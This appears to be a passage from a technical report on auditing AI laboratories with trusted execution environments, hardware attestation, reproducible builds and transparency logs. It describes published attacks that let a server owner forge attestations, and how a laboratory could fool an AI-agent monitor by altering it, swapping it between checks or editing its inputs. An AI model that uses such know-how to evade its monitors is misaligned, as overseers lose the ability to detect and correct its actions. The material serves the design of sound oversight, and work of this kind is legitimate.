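Researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University showed that someone with physical access to a server that uses DDR4, an older type of memory, could defeat Intel's and AMD's protections for data in use. The attack uses a $50 device (SecurityWeek, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*). According to The Hacker News (2025), a rogue cloud provider, or an insider with limited physical access, could use the attack to compromise attestation and plant a backdoor in a protected program.

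A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed with an attack called WireTap that physical access to older Intel servers could expose the key that signs their attestations. In October 2025 the team followed with TEE.fail, which broke the secrecy of protected memory on newer DDR5 servers, including those that run Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers, reports that the team also forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and that the forgery passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

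TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing on GPUs relies on a confidential VM on the CPU, so the researchers could break the GPU's attestation through the CPU.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access and control of the hypervisor can make confidential VMs on Intel and AMD servers use out-of-date data. On Intel's TDX, the attacker can also forge attestations.

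An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes work from ETH Zurich in which a host that controlled only the server's software and motherboard firmware could read and change the memory of AMD confidential VMs and forge their attestations. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time. An organisation that owns its servers always has this administrative control.

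#### What the vendors replied

A *threat model* is a statement of which attackers a product should withstand. Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks fall outside theirs. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it did not plan to release any mitigation for Battering RAM, and it gave the same answer on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which also covers WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News reports that Arm took the same view of Battering RAM.

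AMD treated the Zurich result differently. Its threat model already assumes that a cloud provider may tamper with the motherboard's firmware, so the product should have stopped this attack. The researchers reported it in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for its main server processors from late November and December, and the details became public the following April. Between the report and the fixes, an owner who knew of the flaw could have forged attestations on a fully updated machine.

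AMD's exclusions also extend beyond physical attacks. AMD's *SNPeek* places a set of known side-channel techniques, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, outside the company's threat model. A host organisation with a malicious hypervisor could use them to learn what its auditor was looking for, then prepare its systems to pass. A vendor can still choose to fix a problem that its threat model excludes, at least when firmware can fix it. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a flaw that requires physical access, which AMD patched as an additional defence. By contrast, *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the memory attacks Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a change to the hardware can correct.

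Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these protections are supposed to secure against physical access. The vendors can answer that they published their exclusion of physical attacks, and AMD's notices point to the document that contains it. A hospital that rents a confidential VM mostly worries about other tenants and stolen administrator passwords, and the product protects against those as described. An audit body, however, most needs to stop the party that has the server in its building. When the host organisation owns the machine, it is that party, and the vendors don't claim to protect against its physical attacks.

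### Cost, detection, scale and custody

Defenders of in-house auditing have several replies to the argument that the owner always wins. One is that tampering costs too much, which is a weak reply for the processors on sale today. A company that spends billions on chips can easily afford a $50 device, and the expertise needed to use it is increasingly in print. Cost may still protect the GPU's own signing key, since TEE.fail went through the CPU instead of extracting that key. But this protection helps little while the CPU offers an easier way to forge the same result.

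The risk of being caught could deter a company from tampering with its own servers, but that risk depends more on people than on machines. Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 servers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which might have given them away. De Meulemeester and colleagues built one that is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, so an audit body can't count on a tampered server behaving strangely. It has a slightly better chance of hearing from the technician who installs the device, the manager who orders it or a colleague who asks why a rack is open. A company caught forging its audit would probably suffer more than one that received a bad report. How much this deters a company depends on whether its staff can report safely and whether anyone inspects the building. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory,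 although a successful forgery would leave little evidence.

The number of servers at a large AI company is also a weaker safeguard against tampering than it seems. Defenders can argue that the company would have to tamper with many thousands of servers one at a time, since each Intel processor has its own attestation key and extracting one should compromise only one machine. But a distant verifier can't tell whether an attestation came from the genuine chip or from someone with a stolen copy of its key, as Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains. If the verifier accepts any valid Intel key, the company can use one extracted key to fake attestations for any number of machines.

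An audit body can accept attestations only from chips it has registered, so that a key from a processor bought second-hand would be useless. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestations do not by default identify the company operating the machine, and suggests an existing platform identifier, the PPID, as one way to do this. The host organisation could still attack one of its registered chips, and it might only need to compromise a small part of its fleet to hide a single project.

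The remaining reply, custody, is the only one that disputes the premise that the host organisation holds the chip. If the chip is kept outside the host's building, the host can't use physical access to attack it. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded sites such as cloud data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines. This works well against a thief or a dishonest customer, but when the organisation vouching for the site is also the one under audit, it employs the guards who are supposed to prevent tampering.

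An outside custodian would have to be a cloud provider with no stake in the result, or the audit body itself, perhaps with its own locked cage inside the host organisation's data centre. Either way, the host must trust someone else with machines that may process its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its customers' data. For the most sensitive work, rival parties might want a site that they all guard together. Ruiloba Portilla lists whether anyone can realistically build and maintain such a site as an open question.

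When an auditor program runs in a TEE on an ordinary server that the host organisation owns, the audit body should now assume, unless shown otherwise, that a determined owner could forge the program's reports. It should ask what besides the chip would reveal the forgery. This does not mean that an owner can always defeat its auditor, because a company able to break a chip may still be unable to keep a conspiracy quiet.

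### Chips that resist their owners

Intel and AMD designed their protections assuming that someone else would guard the server. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG) is designed for the possibility that the owner is the attacker. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design meant to withstand even a state that possesses the chips.

Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with its memory and the guarantee processor, which could block or encrypt whatever passes in or out. The enclosure is meant to respond to tampering as well as show visible traces of it, because traces are useful only if somebody inspects the enclosure. If sensors detected an attempt to open it, the system would erase the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

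The design also prevents any single company from controlling firmware signing. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only with signatures from *k* out of *n* authorised parties. With seven parties and a threshold of five, no owner, vendor or government could change the rules alone, and two objectors could not block a change that the rest supported. The processor could also require an update about every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrived.

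Such a deadline gives the signatories a great deal of power, since they could make each new set of rules more restrictive and let chips expire if their owners refused it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that owners could always return to a permanently approved basic version, which might only limit how many chips work together. Owners could compile each update from published source code to check what it does. The chip would never contact anyone without the owner's permission and could run without an internet connection.

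Most of the rules in the report are simple limits, such as a cap on the computation in a training run. One is closer to an AI audit, because the guarantee processor could require large training runs to include a standard set of evaluations. A language model that judges an agent's transcripts would need far more computing power than a small security chip has. It would probably have to run on the accelerator, with the guarantee processor confirming that it did. An auditor program on an ordinary CPU outside the enclosure would have none of this protection.

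FlexHEG is far from deployment. In 2024 its designers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI chip, and did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. They were confident that some version would work but uncertain how secure it could be. The more detailed papers of 2025 put general use years away. In June 2026 Gloria Z still rated approaches that require new chips as further from production than confidential VMs, and no accelerator with a guarantee processor and a self-disabling enclosure appears to be on sale. Nobody has publicly shown that such an enclosure can resist tampering by a well-funded owner. Until someone does, an audit body can't use FlexHEG, though the design shows what overcoming the owner's advantage would require.

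### Trusting the chip's designer

Even if the host organisation never touches the server, the audit body has to trust the company that designed the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key, fused in during manufacture, that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. NVIDIA also runs the service that compares a GPU's attestation with the expected values, so an audit body that uses this service relies on NVIDIA both for the attestation and for checking it.

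Adding a second vendor does not remove the problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a remote party needs evidence from both an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. Each company vouches for a different part of the machine, so evidence from one cannot correct evidence from the other, and a failure at either can undermine trust in the whole machine. TEE.fail demonstrated this when a weakness in CPUs broke GPU attestation.

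Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for anyone who wants to use TEEs to govern AI. An outsider can check software by reading the source code, compiling it and confirming that the result matches the program in use, but there is no comparable way to check a chip. The buyer can't see the design or the factory and has no practical way to compare the finished circuits with a blueprint. An auditor with access to the factory could check, but everyone else would then have to trust that auditor.

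AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate the attestation keys for their chips and issue the certificates for those keys. Anyone who can certify a key can produce a valid attestation of any software, even without a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept and lists it among the problems that have no settled solution. One possibility is a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny irregularities in its manufacture rather than from a key that the vendor made and might have copied.

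Outsiders can inspect little of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing because the system is proprietary and highly complex. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how it works before testing it. The researchers reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA.

Openly designed chips would help. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security chips, and notes that some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already contain such chips. An AI accelerator is far larger than a security chip, but perhaps only the part that holds the keys and records the measurements needs an open design. Even with an open design, fabrication would be hard to check.

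How serious this is depends on who is auditing whom. Gloria Z considers an international treaty, under which a government might pressure a chip maker in its own country, and there the vendor may well be the weakest point. In an ordinary audit of an AI company that bought its chips from NVIDIA, a secret agreement between vendor and customer seems less likely than tampering by the customer, which requires no one else's help. This distinction disappears if the company designs its own chips, because it is then both the vendor and the audited party. Openness wouldn't have prevented the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Intel and AMD had already stated publicly that their products did not cover physical attacks, and customers bought them anyway.

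NVIDIA has also said publicly that it does not want kill switches or backdoors in its GPUs. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while some politicians in Washington wanted exported chips to report their location. In August, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, answered that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a hidden control built into a chip. His example was the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have given the authorities a way into encrypted phone calls. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that the user controls.

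Reber's security argument is strong, since a single switch that could disable a large share of the world's AI chips would be an obvious target. FlexHEG's designers try to reduce this risk by publishing the design and requiring several signatures. But a chip that stops working when its rules expire is still close to what Reber rejected, and NVIDIA seems unlikely to build FlexHEG into its accelerators unless it changes its mind or a government forces it to.

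For now, NVIDIA's policy leaves the power to stop its chips with whoever operates them. Sentry also leaves this power with the operator, who writes its rules. An audit body that wants to halt a model on NVIDIA hardware therefore needs the host organisation or its cloud provider to do it. The audit body must also trust NVIDIA's claim that there is no hidden switch, because the chips are too opaque for outsiders to confirm this or to check that their attestations are accurate.

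## How attestation shows which program is running

An audit body that trusts a chip and its maker can use attestation to find out which program a remote server has loaded. The hardware computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the software, and signs the hash with its own private key. Someone elsewhere then compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the measurement that the approved program should produce.

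A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Suppose an audit body and an AI laboratory agree on a monitor that reads every action the laboratory's coding agents take and alerts the audit body when an agent tampers with its own permissions or logs. The audit body reads the source code and approves version 1.0, and the laboratory installs it on a server it owns. A month later, an engineer adds one line that makes the monitor skip every agent on one project. The altered monitor starts normally and still sends alerts about the other agents, so the audit body sees nothing suspicious in its output.

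Other common security measures could easily fail to detect the change too. *Code signing* attaches a publisher's signature to a program file, which shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The audit body's signature on version 1.0 remains valid, but nothing forces the laboratory to run that file. With *secure boot*, each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage and starts it only if the signature is valid. But a server's owner can usually choose which signatures it accepts, or turn the checks off, and secure boot alone doesn't show an outsider whether the owner has done so.

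An ordinary log is no more reliable than the software that writes it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for AI agents that links records with hashes and allows signatures, so that later edits leave traces. But the altered monitor could omit the skipped project from the start and sign the log with a valid key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that a signature shows which key signed a record, but not which program was using the key.

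Attestation can show which program is running but, unlike secure boot, it doesn't stop an altered program from running. Whoever receives the attestation report decides how to respond.

### From power-on to a signed measurement

The hardware keeps the measurement in a register that software can't set directly. Software can only *extend* the register, which combines its present value with the hash of whatever is about to start:

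new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. If the laboratory's server has four stages, it passes through four values:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware))
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(bootloader))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(kernel))
- R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ H(monitor))

The engineer's extra line changes H(monitor) and therefore R₄. A change to the kernel would alter both R₃ and R₄, and so would loading the same stages in a different order. The laboratory can't then restore the register to the approved value, because finding an input that produces that value is as hard as breaking the hash function. Restarting the server clears the register, but measurement then starts again from the first stage.

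Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, so the kernel records the altered monitor's hash before the monitor runs. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this as a cascade of environments. It is the 2023 guide to attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Nothing measures the first stage, usually boot code in read-only memory, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

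Many servers keep these registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that relies on other components to supply the hashes. TEEs do something similar for a single virtual machine (VM). AMD's SEV-SNP hashes the VM's initial memory before the VM starts. Intel's TDX does the same and adds four registers that software in the VM can extend later. The initial memory may hold only firmware and a kernel, in which case its hash doesn't cover a monitor stored on a disk that the VM opens afterwards. Designers can fix this by including a hash that covers the whole disk in the kernel's measured start-up settings. The kernel then refuses to read any part of the disk that doesn't match.

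An AI monitor's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and prompt, so the measurement must include these too. Bicakci's design for grant agencies measures the software that runs the model, the weights or a verifiable pointer to them, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. Sokolov warns that measuring a model takes engineering work that not every deployment does today. If the laboratory's monitor read its alarm threshold from an unmeasured settings file, the laboratory could raise the threshold until no alarm sounded, and R₄ would stay the same.

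### What the audit body checks

RFC 9334 gives names to the parties in an attestation. The most important are the attester, the verifier and the relying party.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The laboratory's server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The audit body, or a service it chooses |
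| Relying party | Acts on the result | A regulator that allows the agents to run only while the approved monitor is in place |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The audit body |

One organisation can take several of these roles, but if the laboratory also ran the verifier, the regulator would again have to take the laboratory's word for which program is running.

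A check of the monitor, running in a TEE, goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The monitor creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of the public key.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains these two items, the measurement and the version of the chip's firmware.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the vendor's root certificate.
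5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging is off.
6. It compares the measurement with the reference value.
7. It opens an encrypted channel that only the holder of the monitor's new private key can use.

Without the nonce, the laboratory could save a good report and send it again after changing the program. Old firmware may contain a published flaw that lets the server's owner forge reports. Debugging can give the owner access to a VM's memory without changing the measurement of the program inside.

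The new keys stop the laboratory from running the approved monitor in one VM just to answer challenges while taking its alarms from the altered monitor in another. Because the signed report includes the hash of the public key, and the private key never leaves the approved monitor's memory, messages on the encrypted channel must come from the approved monitor. Bicakci uses a similar key, created inside the TEE for each session, to sign every evaluation. All of this assumes that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key or forged a report by other means, which is doubtful when the laboratory owns the server.

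In the example, the altered monitor runs on a genuine, up-to-date chip and passes every check until the measurement fails to match. The mismatch alone doesn't show what changed, so servers with a TPM also keep a list of the hashes of the components they loaded. The verifier can recompute the register from this list, check that the result matches the signed value, and find that only the monitor's entry is different. The verifier still has to ask the laboratory why the monitor changed, because a routine security update would also produce a mismatch.

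A regulator that relies on the result must also guard against replay. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, the server obtains a signed result from the verifier and presents it to others. In their background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A May 2026 draft from the IETF describes two ways to confirm that a result is recent. The relying party can create the nonce and give it to the verifier, or the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result so that the relying party can check it.

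The audit body can also withhold something the monitor needs until it passes attestation. RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after the customer's device passes attestation. Similarly, the audit body could encrypt the monitor's detection prompts and send the key only to the approved program. An altered monitor couldn't decrypt the prompts, and the laboratory couldn't study them to learn what the monitor looks for.

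### The GPU's separate report

If the monitor uses a large language model, it probably needs a GPU, which the CPU's measurement doesn't cover. An NVIDIA GPU uses its own key to sign a report containing a nonce and details of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares this report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The report doesn't identify the model, because the weights reach the GPU as ordinary data. The audit body therefore depends on measured software on the CPU to check the weights before sending them to the GPU.

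Two valid reports don't show that the two chips are working together. The laboratory could pair a report from the monitor's CPU with one from an idle GPU in another rack, even if both contained the same nonce. Software in the confidential VM has to link the two chips. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the VM, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and the host can't read data encrypted with them. Software in the VM then requests the GPU's report, checks it, and sends the model and the agents' transcripts only if the check succeeds. Because the CPU's measurement covers this software, the audit body knows that the VM performs the check. The VM can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report, so that one signature covers both.

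Birkholz and colleagues call a machine of this kind a *composite device*. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. Their example is a large network router in which only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. If the lead attester is compromised, the verifier can't rely on the evidence it sends, as TEE.fail showed.

### Where the reference value comes from

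People can review source code, but the chip measures the compiled program, which is very hard to read. Even if the audit body has studied every line of the monitor's source code, it needs a reason to believe that the compiled program came from that code. If the audit body accepts a compiled file from the laboratory, the engineer's extra line could already be in it, and the measurement would match on every check.

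The laboratory might not even know about the change. In 2020, attackers broke into a build server at SolarWinds, which sells network management software, and added code to the company's updates without changing the source repository. Many companies and government agencies installed the updates before investigators traced the code to the build machines.

#### Reproducible builds

With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. The audit body can compile the monitor on its own computer, calculate the file's measurement and use that as the reference value.

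Repeating a build exactly is difficult. Compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps and folder names, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Some builds contain digital signatures that use random numbers. Every library the program depends on has to be reproducible too. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of Debian packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

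A reproducible build also protects people only if someone independent repeats it. A laboratory may not want to publish its monitor's code, and then the public has to rely on the few parties with access to it. Nobody can rebuild a large model's weights from a recipe in this way. The hash of the weights identifies one file, and the audit body has to test that file to evaluate it.

#### Attestable builds

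Hugenroth and colleagues, at Cambridge and Johannes Kepler University Linz, use attestation to connect a compiled program to its source code. Their system starts a new TEE from a published image for each build. A small program inside the TEE, the enclave client, opens a sandbox, which downloads the source code and reports its hash. The enclave client accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's build scripts run, so a malicious script can't replace it. The sandbox then compiles the program and reports the hash of the finished file. The hardware signs the measurement of the build image together with both hashes.

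The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run arbitrary code, and the TEE alone wouldn't stop them from tampering with the enclave client in the same VM.

The researchers tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves by building the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and nine smaller programs, including five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible. An ordinary sandboxed server took 1 hour 22 minutes to build all eleven. The attestable version took 1 hour 34 minutes, or 14% longer, and a version with a stronger sandbox took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer. These times exclude an average of 42.1 seconds to start each TEE. The text editor NeoVim compiled 10% faster in the TEE, probably because all its files were in memory, but 69% slower with the stronger sandbox. Delays of this size hardly matter for a monitor that changes every few weeks.

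Attestable builds suit a laboratory that wants to keep its code private. The audit body could review the source under a confidentiality agreement and record its hash. A regulator could then confirm that the running monitor came from the reviewed source without seeing the code. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could attest to test results, so the regulator might also learn that the monitor had passed the audit body's tests.

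The method moves trust from the build server to the maker of the TEE. The researchers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, but the proofs assume that the TEE works. They also expected makers to fix most TEE flaws promptly, which looks optimistic now that AMD and Intel have declined to fix some vulnerabilities to physical attack. Still, the audit body can have the program built in a data centre that the laboratory doesn't control, where physical attacks are less of a concern than on the laboratory's own server. To rely less on any one maker, the audit body could run a reproducible build in TEEs from three different makers. If the three results agree, it can trust them as long as one maker is honest.

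A compromised compiler remains a problem. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in 1984 how a compiler could add a hidden flaw to the programs it compiled and keep doing so even after someone rebuilt the compiler from clean source. The prototype includes its compilers in the measured build image. This wouldn't prevent the attack, but if a compiler were later found to be compromised, the audit body could identify every program built with it.

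#### Transparency logs

The laboratory could still show the audit body one reference value and the regulator another, or replace last month's value and claim nothing had changed. A *transparency log* is a public list to which new entries can be added, but nobody can change or remove old ones unnoticed. It arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree, where each branch point holds the hash of the two values below it. The single hash at the top therefore depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the way to the top, about 20 for a million entries. A second proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries.

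The operator could still keep two trees and show each to different people. Independent witnesses guard against this by comparing the top hashes they receive. Hugenroth and colleagues also use the log to announce revocations, for example after someone finds a flaw in a TEE. They would have users ask for an up-to-date proof before trusting a program.

A log can reveal a dishonest reference value but can't correct it. Bicakci therefore recommends that an independent institution keep the list of approved values, since an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. The laboratory would have the same conflict if it kept its own list.

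### Signed records of what an agent did

Attestation identifies the monitor, but months later an investigator may want to know which program handled a particular action. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 attach hardware evidence to records of individual actions or tasks.

Sokolov starts from a signed record of each action, which lists who or what authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. His method hashes the outcome together with a verifier's nonce and includes the hash in the data the TPM signs. One signature then covers both the outcome and the registers that describe the machine.

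He tried this on one workstation with a software imitation of a TPM. One register held a number that stood for the AI model. When everything was in order, the verdict was "Attested". When he changed the number to represent a swapped model, the signature remained valid but the registers no longer matched, and the verdict was "Contested". Replaying an old report against a new nonce gave "Expired". The check rejected a genuine report paired with a forged outcome. The laboratory's altered monitor would be "Contested", because its records were properly signed and authorised but came from a program that nobody had approved.

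The experiment shows only that the steps work together. It used a synthetic record and an imitation TPM, which whoever runs it can make sign anything, and Sokolov never measured an actual model file. His method also can't show that the model would give the same answer again. Language models often generate text partly at random, and even with the randomness fixed, small differences in the order of a GPU's arithmetic can change the result. An audit body that reruns the monitor on an old transcript may therefore get a different verdict even if nobody has tampered with anything.

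TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would govern the specification. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the format reuses existing standards, including the roles defined in RFC 9334.

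The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, the developer preview from June, describes a payments agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an AMD server. The record contains the model's version, a hash of its weights, the measurement of the software environment, and a hash of the policy, with a note that the system enforces it. It also classifies the data as confidential, identifies where the software was built, and includes a hash of the agent's three tool calls. The remaining fields are a verifier's result, a link to a public log, and a public key.

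Unlike an ordinary signed log, such a record identifies the model, policy and software environment, in a form that could work across Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. However, the sample includes the time of issue but no nonce, and a TEE often has no trusted clock. It also includes the verifier's favourable result but not the chip's signed report, so someone with only this record would have to trust the verifier or obtain the report separately.

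The hash of the tool calls can show that nobody edited the list afterwards, but an investigator needs the list itself to learn what the agent did, and has to trust the attested software to have recorded every call. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore overstates the case in saying that companies can prove what their AI agents "actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026). The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which is a sign of interest but not of use, since automated systems repeatedly download Python packages.

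Other formats are being developed. An August draft from the IETF (2026) outlines the same combination of action record and hardware evidence as Sokolov's paper. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose signed records that also include the agent's messages and reasoning traces. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit, and neither is yet a standard.

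### What can change after the report

A valid report describes the software that a genuine chip had loaded by the time it signed, but the monitor may behave differently afterwards. If an agent took control of the monitor by exploiting a flaw in it, R₄ would stay the same because no new program had started. Linux can hash each program file before running it, and a system called Keylime has a verifier check these hashes continuously. This would detect a new program on the monitor's machine, but not a change that exists only in memory.

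The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. The hashes in the report may date from a start-up months earlier. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces: signed timestamps, which need a trustworthy clock, and *epoch IDs*, values that a central service sends at intervals to many machines at once. Epoch IDs suit a large fleet because the verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each machine. With any of these methods, the software could change just after the chip signs.

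The audit body therefore has to repeat the check. If it checked every day at noon, the laboratory could run the altered monitor between checks and restore the approved one at 11:55. Checking at random times would make this riskier for the laboratory. The encrypted channel helps more, because the monitor's private key exists only in the memory of the running program. If the laboratory restarts the server with another program, the key disappears and the channel breaks. The audit body can demand a new attestation before it accepts another connection, and treat unexplained gaps as possible tampering. RFC 9334 also describes a stricter measure, a protected timer that restarts a machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results.

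Legitimate updates also cause a mismatch. If the laboratory installs a security fix for the kernel, R₃ and R₄ change even though the monitor is the same. To allow for this, the audit body can review the new version, publish its reference value, and accept both the old and new values while the laboratory updates its servers. It must then withdraw the old value, or the laboratory could return to a version with a known flaw. Urgent fixes are harder, because the laboratory may want to install one within hours, before the audit body has reviewed it.

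Intel's SGX reports both a hash of the program and a hash of its signer's public key, so a verifier can approve the signer instead of each version of the software. Updates then need no new reference value. This is safe only if the audit body, or someone else it trusts, holds the signing key. If the laboratory holds it, the laboratory can sign the engineer's altered monitor too, and the check will pass.

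Finally, the audit body should accept reports only from chips it has registered. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company network, which should admit the company's own laptops and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The audit body can record each chip's key when the laboratory installs the server, preferably with its own inspector present. For a large fleet, it can issue its own certificate for each machine it has inspected, so that verifiers need to store only the audit body's key. Someone then has to inspect every replacement server before the audit body can accept reports from its monitor.

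Reports that identify a machine and its firmware could also help an attacker find a server with a known weakness. The laboratory can reasonably ask to send the full evidence only to the verifier, and just the signed result to the regulator.

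## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Suppose the laboratory's server passes every check. The chip is genuine, nobody has stolen its key, and the measurement matches the monitor that the audit body approved. The audit body then knows which program the server loaded, but not whether anyone is properly supervising the laboratory's agents. That depends on five separate claims, most of which can be false even when every check passes.

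| Claim | How it could be false despite a valid attestation |
|---|---|
| Identity: the approved program is running | Someone has broken the chip, or changed the program in memory since the check |
| True inputs: what the program reads is accurate | The laboratory edits the agents' transcripts before the monitor reads them |
| Coverage: the program receives all the relevant activity | Some agents run on servers without a monitor |
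| Judgement: the program reaches the right verdicts | The monitor mistakes sabotage for ordinary debugging |
| Delivery: the verdicts reach the audit body | The laboratory blocks an alarm on its way out |

Attestation proves only the identity claim. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which proposes an AI auditor that runs in a TEE, similarly argues that a TEE can prove that a certain program ran, but not that a dataset or codebase has a property that takes judgement to recognise. Several prototypes from 2025 and 2026 supplement attestation and are intended to prove more of the five claims.

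### Tests in which the audit body writes the questions

True inputs are easiest to ensure in a test, because the audit body supplies the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a test for a model provider that won't share its weights and an auditor that won't share its questions.

The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator. The auditor and the provider then encrypt their material and send it to a newly started TEE, which runs the test in a sandbox. The TEE signs the result together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes them all in a transparency log. When customers later use the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs each reply.

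The design has six security goals:

1. *Model verifiability*: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
2. *Audit verifiability*: the attestation ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
3. *Confidentiality*: the weights and the audit data stay secret.
4. *Transparency*: the hashes of the TEE's software, the model and the audit are public, and outsiders can check how the software was built.
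5. *Statelessness*: nothing from one session remains for the next.
6. *Output verifiability*: a customer can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

These goals cover identity thoroughly, and the hash of the questions secures the inputs. Customers who check their replies also get coverage of their own use, but not of anything the provider does internally. None of the goals concerns whether the questions are good. The threat model also excludes denial of service, so the design doesn't stop a provider from switching the server off before a bad result comes out.

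The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore chose a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
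|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper reports that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. But the second figure compares the ordinary CPU server with the GPU. At the listed prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using a GPU with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times.

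The design lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. That attestation doesn't prove to the regulator that the two behave alike. On the same test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, though some of that gap may come from a difference in how much text each set-up could process at once.

#### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

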